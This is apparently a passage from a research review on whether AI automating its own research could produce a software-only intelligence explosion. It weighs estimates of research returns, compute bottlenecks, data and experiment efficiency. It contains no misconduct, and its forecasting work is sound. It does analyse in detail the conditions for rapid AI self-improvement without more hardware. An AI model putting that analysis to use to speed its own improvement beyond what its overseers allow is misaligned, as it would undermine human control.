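Forethought starts from the estimates for computer vision and the other software fields, which mostly lie above 1, and adds a rough calculation for algorithms in general. In a study of many families of algorithms, the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Together, these rates put r at about 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this number, which is warranted because most programmers have never tried to invent a better algorithm.

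Forethought then adjusts its estimate of r upward for two reasons. The first is improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods that let a model think faster. One such improvement often helps with a particular task as much as a 5-fold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. The second is new capabilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, such as those gained when training with human feedback turned models from imitators of internet text into useful assistants. Forethought thinks each adjustment might double r, and its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

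The later estimates for the whole stack provide a rough check on the first adjustment. Going from 3-fold to 3.5-fold progress a year raises r by 14%, while going to 10-fold slightly more than doubles it. The adjustment is therefore about right if Ho's 2026 figure of 10-fold is correct, and much too large if the 3.5-fold estimate by Whitfill and his colleagues is closer. The second adjustment is harder to test. It may also count some progress twice, because human feedback both saves compute and adds abilities.

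These estimates all describe research done while the supply of chips was growing. Progress may have depended on that growth, so Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply. Davidson and Houlden later chose a similar central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

### Removing compute's contribution

Ho and Whitfill think the reduction should be larger. Their estimates of r from published papers are mostly above 1, but they consider papers a poor stand-in for research, so they also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. OpenAI's compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3 (about 3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85. They assumed that software efficiency grew at 1.1, or 3-fold a year.

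To combine staff and compute, Ho and Whitfill needed compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts the share at 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used 67% as their central value. Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

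That is the return when staff and compute grow together. In a software-only explosion, only research labour grows. Ho and Whitfill assume that research effort follows a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas:

R = L^(1−ε) · E^ε

E is experiment compute and ε is its share, here two thirds. If E is fixed, a 1% increase in research labour raises research effort by only a third of a per cent. The feedback loop therefore works as if r were a third of its measured value, which lowers 0.96 to 0.32. The same correction lowers the estimates for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the top of the range for language models stays above the threshold, at 1.07.

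This result is not very sensitive to the rate of progress. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the correction lowers r from 2.0 to 0.67. Efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year for the corrected r to exceed 1 with compute's share at two thirds. Compute's share matters more. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the corrected r exceeds 1 only when the share is below about 16%, but with 10-fold growth the share can be as high as 53%. Ho and Whitfill's range of 59% to 75% is above both limits.

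The weak point of the calculation is its treatment of compute. A share of the budget equals an elasticity only if companies divide their money well, and they may be guessing. The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that thought can replace experiments to a moderate degree, but estimates range from almost not at all to a great deal. Finally, the formula holds E fixed while software improves, but Forethought argues that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency let researchers run twice as many equally useful experiments on the same chips, research effort would double too, and the result would be the uncorrected 0.96 at 3-fold progress a year, or 2.0 at 10-fold.

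Ho and Whitfill also object to the model itself. Jones's law describes economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would grow by many orders of magnitude in a few years. Unlike the rival theory that Trammell describes, the law also puts no ceiling on the pace of progress, even though some experiments have to finish before others can begin. Even a correct estimate of r from past growth could therefore be misleading about what a sudden, very large increase in AI researchers would achieve.

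Part of Forethought's case still holds. The evidence still suggests that AI software has become efficient faster than the number of people working on it has grown, and estimates based on company inputs may be too low because they leave out academic research. Gains from post-training and new capabilities also remain possible, though their size is uncertain. But growing compute may have produced much of the historical progress, so it no longer follows that r would be above 1 with a fixed stock of chips. The two sides are closer on this than their conclusions suggest. Forethought roughly halves its range to allow for fixed hardware, while Ho and Whitfill divide by three. Dividing Forethought's starting range of 1 to 4 by three would give about 0.3 to 1.3, which still includes the threshold of 1.

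### Experiments that could narrow the range

More statistical analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle the question, because the number of researchers, compute and efficiency all grew together. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful improvements they find. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well, compute's share of the contribution to research progress would be much lower than company spending implies.

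A second kind of experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with small trials. A third would separate the effects of better data and better algorithms by changing one and holding the other fixed. Existing studies compare published models that differ in both. If better data accounts for much of the progress, an explosion could be less likely, although Ho and Whitfill add that AI systems might learn to produce and filter data themselves.

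In these experiments, testing an idea at the scale of the best models takes as much compute as training one of them, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents replace the human researchers. It would cost even less for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If compute's share is two thirds, and setting duplication aside, doubling the researchers should bring only about 26% more progress, and doubling the compute about 59% more. If managers expected nearly double the progress from the extra researchers alone, their estimates would be inconsistent with how their companies spend money.

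## Whether better algorithms pay off without larger training runs or new data

The estimates of r for language models come from years in which companies enlarged their training runs several-fold a year. In a software-only explosion, training compute (T) would stay fixed, so past returns are a good guide only if the same inventions would have helped as much without that growth. Some would have helped less, because they save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to algorithms may also have come from better training data.

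### Which inventions made training more efficient

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this gain. They started with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much each swap changed the compute needed to predict text equally well.

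Most components saved little compute. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from a better position for a step called normalisation, followed by 1.67 from a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The savings also overlapped. Four changes that researchers had made since 2017 would have cut compute 3.55-fold if their separate effects had multiplied, but a model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as a model with none.

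Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of many sizes to find out which gains depended on scale. As compute grew, older and newer Transformers improved at almost the same rate, but LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an earlier design that reads text one word at a time, improved more slowly. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable prediction error, but only 14% of an LSTM's. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments. By extrapolation, it would be about 77-fold with the compute used in 2017 and 352-fold with that used in 2023.

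The other scale-dependent change was rebalancing model size and training data, which Tadepalli counts among the easy gains. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a company with 100 times more compute would make its model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases both roughly tenfold, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this figure without training any models, and it assumes that companies had followed the old rule.

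Together, the changes counted account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 11.7 doublings, and 10.4 of those doublings come from the two scale-dependent changes. The other changes add up to a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, which is the 9% a year in Tadepalli's average. For a small training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for a decade.

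These totals depend on a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 operations to the roughly 10^22 assumed in the 2023 figures. If the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, adds that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales.

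The dependence on scale could also be stronger than the study suggests. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two later estimates, one of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and one of 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. Nobody has cleanly measured whether the same is true of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind today's reasoning models. Tillman expects that it is, because a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from.

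### What happens if training compute stops growing

Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Tillman calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

If efficiency grows half as fast, r is halved. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, based on published papers, would fall from 1.89 to 0.95, just below the threshold, before accounting for experiment compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that halving r "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

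An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows the problem in its most extreme form. The usual assumption is that algorithmic efficiency and training compute simply multiply to give capability:

C = A · T

They compare this with a model in which algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The table shows what happens when T is fixed at 100 and algorithms keep improving.

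| A | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

In the second model, capability stops at T², or 10,000. Further efficiency gains add nothing to capability, so the loop through more capable AI researchers has zero strength however high r is. Running the trained AI with less compute could still increase the number of AI researchers.

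Suppose T doubles to 200 while A stays at 400. Capability rises to 40,000 with no new invention. Researchers usually infer A by dividing capability by compute, and that ratio has risen from 100 to 200, so they would conclude that algorithms had become twice as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues describe a real version of this mistake. If companies train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer on ever more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not to grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

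Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to be optimistic about progress with fixed compute. Perhaps algorithms favour large training runs because researchers had growing budgets and looked for methods that would use them. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than they would ever have, and could not have tested them. AI researchers with a fixed compute budget would look for ways to get more out of it, as academic groups already do to some extent.

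This is plausible, but it explains only part of the pattern. A method that cut the compute needed tenfold at every scale would have been just as valuable to the richest companies, and Ho asks why nobody has found more such methods. A huge AI workforce might find them. But if it has to search for a different kind of algorithm, estimates of r from past searches are a poor guide to how quickly it would find one.

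A fixed stock of compute can also be large. Tillman points out that each new scale may make some algorithms useful that nobody had reason to try before. If an explosion began after years of chip purchases, many of these algorithms could still be undiscovered. In the toy model, the outcome depends on how far A is below T when the chips stop arriving.

### How much of the progress came from data

Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Better data could explain part of the gap. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data has mattered more than algorithms in recent years. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with almost the same design as Meta's earlier Llama 2 but far better results. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts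 of generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge presents his argument as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested at small scale how much newer data and newer model-building recipes each improve training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

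These results are compatible with Gundlach's. The period Patel and Han studied begins after the switch to Transformers, which produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach's team also trained and tested every model on text from the same source, so their experiments could not detect the benefit of choosing better text.

But data quality may matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has room for only the most useful text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave it training repeatedly on the same pages. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments cannot show. And their text collections are mostly selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much companies can filter it.

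The experiment covers only pretraining, though much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If data is the main driver, fixed training compute is less of an obstacle to an explosion, provided AI can supply the data.

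### Which data AI can produce for itself

Selecting training data from existing text looks easy to automate. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could train models on different selections and compare the results. But Cunningham and colleagues expect such filtering to bring only a one-time gain, and see more potential in the data that companies use after pretraining.

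Much of that data consists of training environments, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. AI can write a programming exercise with tests, or a mathematical problem with a checkable answer, then generate many solutions and keep the correct ones. Forethought argues that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so the successful solutions can be better than the model's usual work. Where no automatic check exists, a model can think at length about an answer, and its successor can learn to give an equally good one quickly. This uses inference compute, which is also fixed.

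Training a model on another model's output does not always improve the leading model. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been trained this way until BERT existed. This kind of copying reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability without raising the highest level anyone has reached.

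Other data still comes from people. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a data company might hire an expert in cross-border company buyouts to build a simulated workplace, with documents, spreadsheets and standards for success. AI agents can now do parts of this work, including interviewing the expert, but the knowledge still comes from the expert. Facts about how a particular factory or office works also have to come from outside.

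The software loop needs much less than this, because AI systems only have to become better at AI research. Their developers can observe and record that work in-house and build practice tasks from it. But Forethought notes that there is plenty of code to learn from and far less material that demonstrates good research judgement. It thinks a shortage of such data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

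Once AI surpasses the best human researchers, it has no better human examples to copy and has to create its own. Training data would also be scarce for new techniques. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs, but a method that AI had just invented would have no such literature. Because models need many more examples than people do, AI would have to write much of that literature itself.

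Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive doublings would otherwise take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, making each one 50% longer gives 9, 6.3 and 4.5 months, which is still an acceleration. But progress would slow down if the proportional delay grew quickly enough. For example, if the three doublings took 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long, they would last 9, 9.5 and 10.1 months. Forethought gives no measurement that rules out such a growing delay.

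Current systems are not close to automating all of AI research. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 leading models 45 AI research tasks, including some on choosing training data. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. That figure may understate their ability, because the best possible score can be zero prediction error, which no model of human text could reach. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of existing methods, identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint. If a test accepts wrong answers, a system that generates its own exercises will learn from those answers as if they were correct.

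### Telling the explanations apart

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to extend Patel and Han's grid to much larger training runs and include reinforcement learning. If a new training recipe applied to old data saves the same proportion of compute at 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23 operations, the gain is independent of scale over that range, and an intelligence explosion on fixed chips could use it in full. If the saving grows with scale, past progress depended on larger training runs. If most of the saving appears only after new data replaces the old, Millidge is right. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales, which alone would settle much of the question about algorithms.

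For data, Patel and Han suggest comparing a model trained repeatedly on a small collection of excellent text with one trained on an AI-written expansion of it. A similar test could compare models trained on practice tasks written by experts with models trained on tasks that AI wrote and checked without human help. Researchers would need to repeat these comparisons over several generations of models, because an AI-made supply that works once could become more expensive with each generation.

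## Whether research stalls without more computing power for experiments

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea will work until they try it. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, had to train a model with four improvements to the Transformer to find out that the savings largely overlapped. Such trials use experiment compute (E), which stays fixed in a software-only explosion, so a company could have millions of AI researchers and still lack the chips to test most of their ideas.

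Tom Davidson describes the worry that research will stall without more computing power, and argues against it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can plan their experiments more carefully, but only up to a point. After that, a sceptic would say, each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, the chips can run only a limited number, and progress slows.

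### How companies divide their computing power

Final training runs use a small part of companies' research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, based on press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5 made up 9.6% of that. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. That money would have paid for all the final runs about nine times over, or for about 900 trials at a hundredth of their combined size.

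The accounts that two much smaller Chinese companies published when they went public show a similar pattern. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because failed jobs and waits between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments.

Later figures do not separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2025 at $9 billion, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for R&D and half for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

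These shares limit how much a company could gain by moving chips from one use to another. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2025, it could have roughly doubled its R&D compute, but only once. Tadepalli leaves to future research how best to divide R&D chips between AI researchers and experiments.

The 2024 figures also suggest that compute's share of research spending may be higher than Ho and Whitfill assumed. Their lowest figure, 59%, counted only $1 billion of OpenAI's spending as research compute. Counting everything except the final training runs, about $4.5 billion, raises the share to 87% with the same salaries. That is probably too high, since some of the money went to synthetic data and unreleased models, but the share depends heavily on what counts as an experiment.

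### The ceiling on what extra researchers can add

How much a huge AI workforce could achieve with fixed chips depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is:

R = [a·E^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, and L is research labour. Today's levels of R, E and L all count as 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, is compute's share of the contribution at that starting point. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other, and gives the elasticity of substitution:

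σ = 1/(1−ρ)

At ρ = 1, researchers and compute are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula that Ho and Whitfill used, in which extra researchers help less and less but there is no upper limit. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and a limit appears. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains. With E still at 1, research effort can therefore never exceed:

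maximum R = a^(1/ρ)

For a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling on research effort is about 5.7. The table shows how quickly effort approaches it when a is 0.5, the value Forethought uses.

| ρ | σ | R with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
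| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

A value of 0.5 for a is generous, judging by how companies spend. If a is instead 0.67, Ho and Whitfill's central share, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.7 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.4 for ρ = −0.2.

Acceleration would also end well before research effort reached its ceiling. With a = 0.5, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to research effort, an elasticity of 0.5. If ρ is −0.4, this elasticity falls to 0.28 once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.06 once it has grown a thousandfold. Progress accelerates only while r multiplied by the elasticity is above 1, so r would have to exceed 2 at the start and 3.5 after the tenfold increase.

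### The sceptics' argument from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, used this production function to argue against a software-only explosion. If experiments and insight are complements, they wrote in a passage that Forethought quotes, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That estimate was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch's researchers concluded that at this value an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

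Davidson was not sure where the figure of "less than an order of magnitude" came from, but the elasticities above give the same result. A tenfold gain in efficiency gives ten times as many AI researchers, and by then r would have to be above 3.5 for progress to keep accelerating, while the highest central estimate of r for language models is 1.89.

In an April 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil again gave experiment compute, along with the need for real-world data, as the main reason for rejecting a software-only explosion. The comparison with manufacturing is the weak point in this argument, because AI researchers routinely test ideas at a small fraction of full scale, while a washing-machine factory cannot test a new production line at a thousandth of its size.

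### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They looked at how four companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace people, a company should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If it can't, compute per employee should hardly change. In the regression, σ is the percentage increase in compute per employee for each one per cent fall in the price of compute relative to wages.

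The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu analysed them in two ways:

- In the first version, the research input is the total amount of research compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much per employee, so the two inputs are strong substitutes.
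- In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. It equals research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller trials. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

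The same spending data lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the input is measured in units of compute or in experiments near the frontier. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if it could replace people. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

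If σ is above 1, software-only progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1 and nothing reduces the computing power that experiments need, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements become easier to find as software advances (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because it would let a human research team of constant size produce an explosion by itself.

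Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which counts against the first version, because the estimate should not have changed if total compute were the right input. But the second version relies on worse data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

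Using the wrong value for the ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, so it matters little that Denain and Wu later found that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be far off. Assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, yet the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

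Other data problems affect both versions. The staff numbers include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in a given year.

In Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, the second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13, but the first is less stable. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of compute also reflects better algorithms, which let researchers do more with each chip. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With a standard error of 0.10, it is compatible with Cobb–Douglas and also with a distant ceiling, about 325 times today's research effort if a is 0.5.

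Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2026 and judged it mixed. They think the limited data available rule out an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they have to.

### Cheaper, smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson argues in one reply that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. With more efficient algorithms, a company can run more experiments on models of a given ability using the same chips, so the number of experiments, which sceptics treat as fixed, would grow too.

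Efficiency gains can ease the shortage of computing power if experiments on models of today's ability remain useful, but not if researchers have to test ideas near the frontier. With training compute fixed, doubling efficiency makes the frontier model more capable, but a trial that uses 1% of the chips needed for that model still takes as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues likewise argue in a note that efficiency gains help research runs and final runs in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

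Forethought responds that this objection "proves too much". Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This makes it hard to believe that progress simply depends on the number of such experiments. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have hidden a growing shortage of compute for experiments. Much of the measured progress also came from methods that help more in larger runs, so the growth of training runs may have kept the measured rate up. The argument is also about the whole world's compute, and little is known about how many near-frontier experiments the leading companies could run before 2024.

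Learning from smaller experiments could also ease the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can extrapolate from trials a thousandth of the size of its largest runs can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. If this advantage stays constant, it speeds up research but does not change the conditions for an explosion. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller trials.

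The evidence is mixed on how much small training runs reveal about large ones. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. A single small run would have greatly understated the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, but a series of runs of increasing size would have shown that advantage growing. Other improvements, such as a training recipe that stops very large runs from breaking down, may not show any benefit in small runs.

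More capable researchers could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Estimates from manufacturing don't show how much this would help, because they measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. The sceptics' formula gives a maximum of 5.7 times, even with an unlimited workforce, when a is 0.5, so at least one of the two must be wrong. Both the eight guesses and the estimate from American factories are weak evidence.

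### How much weight the formula can bear

Forethought also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. At ρ = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress even six times as fast as today. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts ceilings below 30, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. With a = 0.5, his judgment rules out values of ρ below −0.3 and casts doubt on values below −0.2. With a = 0.67, a ceiling of at least 10 requires ρ above about −0.17.

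This argument infers the parameter from an intuition about the answer, so it can't persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

Another objection is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise that ratio by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings, but it applies as much to Forethought's preferred values of ρ as to the sceptics'. Nobody has tested whether ρ stays constant over such a range, and compute could be more of a bottleneck at very high ratios.

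Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in this way within days or weeks, rather than the years or decades human firms take. But some of the new methods would need testing on the same limited chips. In an extreme example Davidson mentions, AI researchers replace an experiment completely by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads. This shows that substitution is possible in principle, but with a fixed supply of chips it would be very wasteful, because the AI researchers' thinking runs on chips too.

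Another reply, which Davidson ranks as the strongest or close to it, is that AI might improve by several routes, such as better scaffolding or self-generated training data, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. This is a fair criticism of applying a single ρ to all of AI research. But both of those routes also use compute, since developers have to run models to test scaffolding, and companies already spend some of their R&D compute on synthetic data. A route that needs few experiments would also have to offer enough improvements to sustain an explosion by itself.

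Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. According to Forethought, values in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests that they matter sooner: with 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, Davidson considers the returns to research "comfortably good enough" for an explosion, whereas Ho and Whitfill got a corrected r of only 0.32. They differ mainly because Ho and Whitfill assume that better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs.

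The two sides are closer on the overall outcome. Davidson defends the idea of a software-only explosion but gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Davidson also finds it hard to say whether the two sides, Epoch being the other, really disagree about the conclusion.

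### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The production function describes what a given mix of researchers and chips can do at one moment. An explosion also depends on how much more the same chips can do after years of improvements. A different model builds this into Jones's law by giving labour and compute separate exponents and letting efficiency multiply both:

dA/dt = δ · (K·A)^p · (E·A^κ)^q · A^(1−β)

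K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and p and q are the exponents on labour and experiments. κ (kappa) measures how much gains in software efficiency increase the number of useful experiments the same chips can run. A one per cent gain in efficiency allows one per cent more useful experiments if κ is 1, and no additional ones if κ is 0.

With K and E fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(p + κq − β), so progress accelerates if p + κq is greater than β. This version has no ceiling, and a shortage of compute weakens the loop by a constant proportion rather than by more and more as the workforce grows.

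*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, also gives labour and compute separate exponents. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more pessimistic and treats experiment compute as the only research input. In that model, extra AI researchers contribute nothing, and if compute is fixed, efficiency grows more slowly as ideas get harder to find. It is hard to tell from past data which model is right, because companies increased staff and compute together.

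Replacing E with E·A^κ in the production function combines the two approaches. If κ is 1, labour and experiments grow at the same rate, the ceiling rises with them, and the condition for acceleration is r > 1 whatever the value of σ. If κ and σ are both below 1, experiments eventually become the limiting input, and progress keeps accelerating only if κ · r > 1.

The table shows the smallest κ that would sustain acceleration for three values of r. The Cobb–Douglas column assumes that compute's share is two thirds.

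| r | κ needed with Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | κ needed in the long run if σ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's inputs) | above 1 | above 1 |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden's central value) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill, from published papers) | 0.29 | 0.53 |

In this form, much of the disagreement is about κ. Davidson argues that efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, which implies that κ is close to 1. The view that researchers must always test ideas near the frontier implies that κ is close to 0. If κ is high, the estimate of σ matters much less, but even a high κ does not sustain acceleration if r is below 1.

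Nobody has published an estimate of κ, but AI companies could make a rough one from their own records. For each improvement, they would divide the size of the trials that convinced them to adopt it by the size of the final training run. If that fraction has halved each time efficiency doubled, κ is about 1. If it is the same as it was five years ago, κ is close to 0.

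## What happens while AI can do only part of the research

The threshold of r > 1 applies to research that AI does entirely by itself. Until AI can do that, people have to do the rest, and better software does not give a company more people.

### The work left to people

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do nine days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, the tenth day remains, so the team can finish at most ten times as many projects. If AI's share rose from 90% to 99%, the limit would rise to a hundred times as many. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

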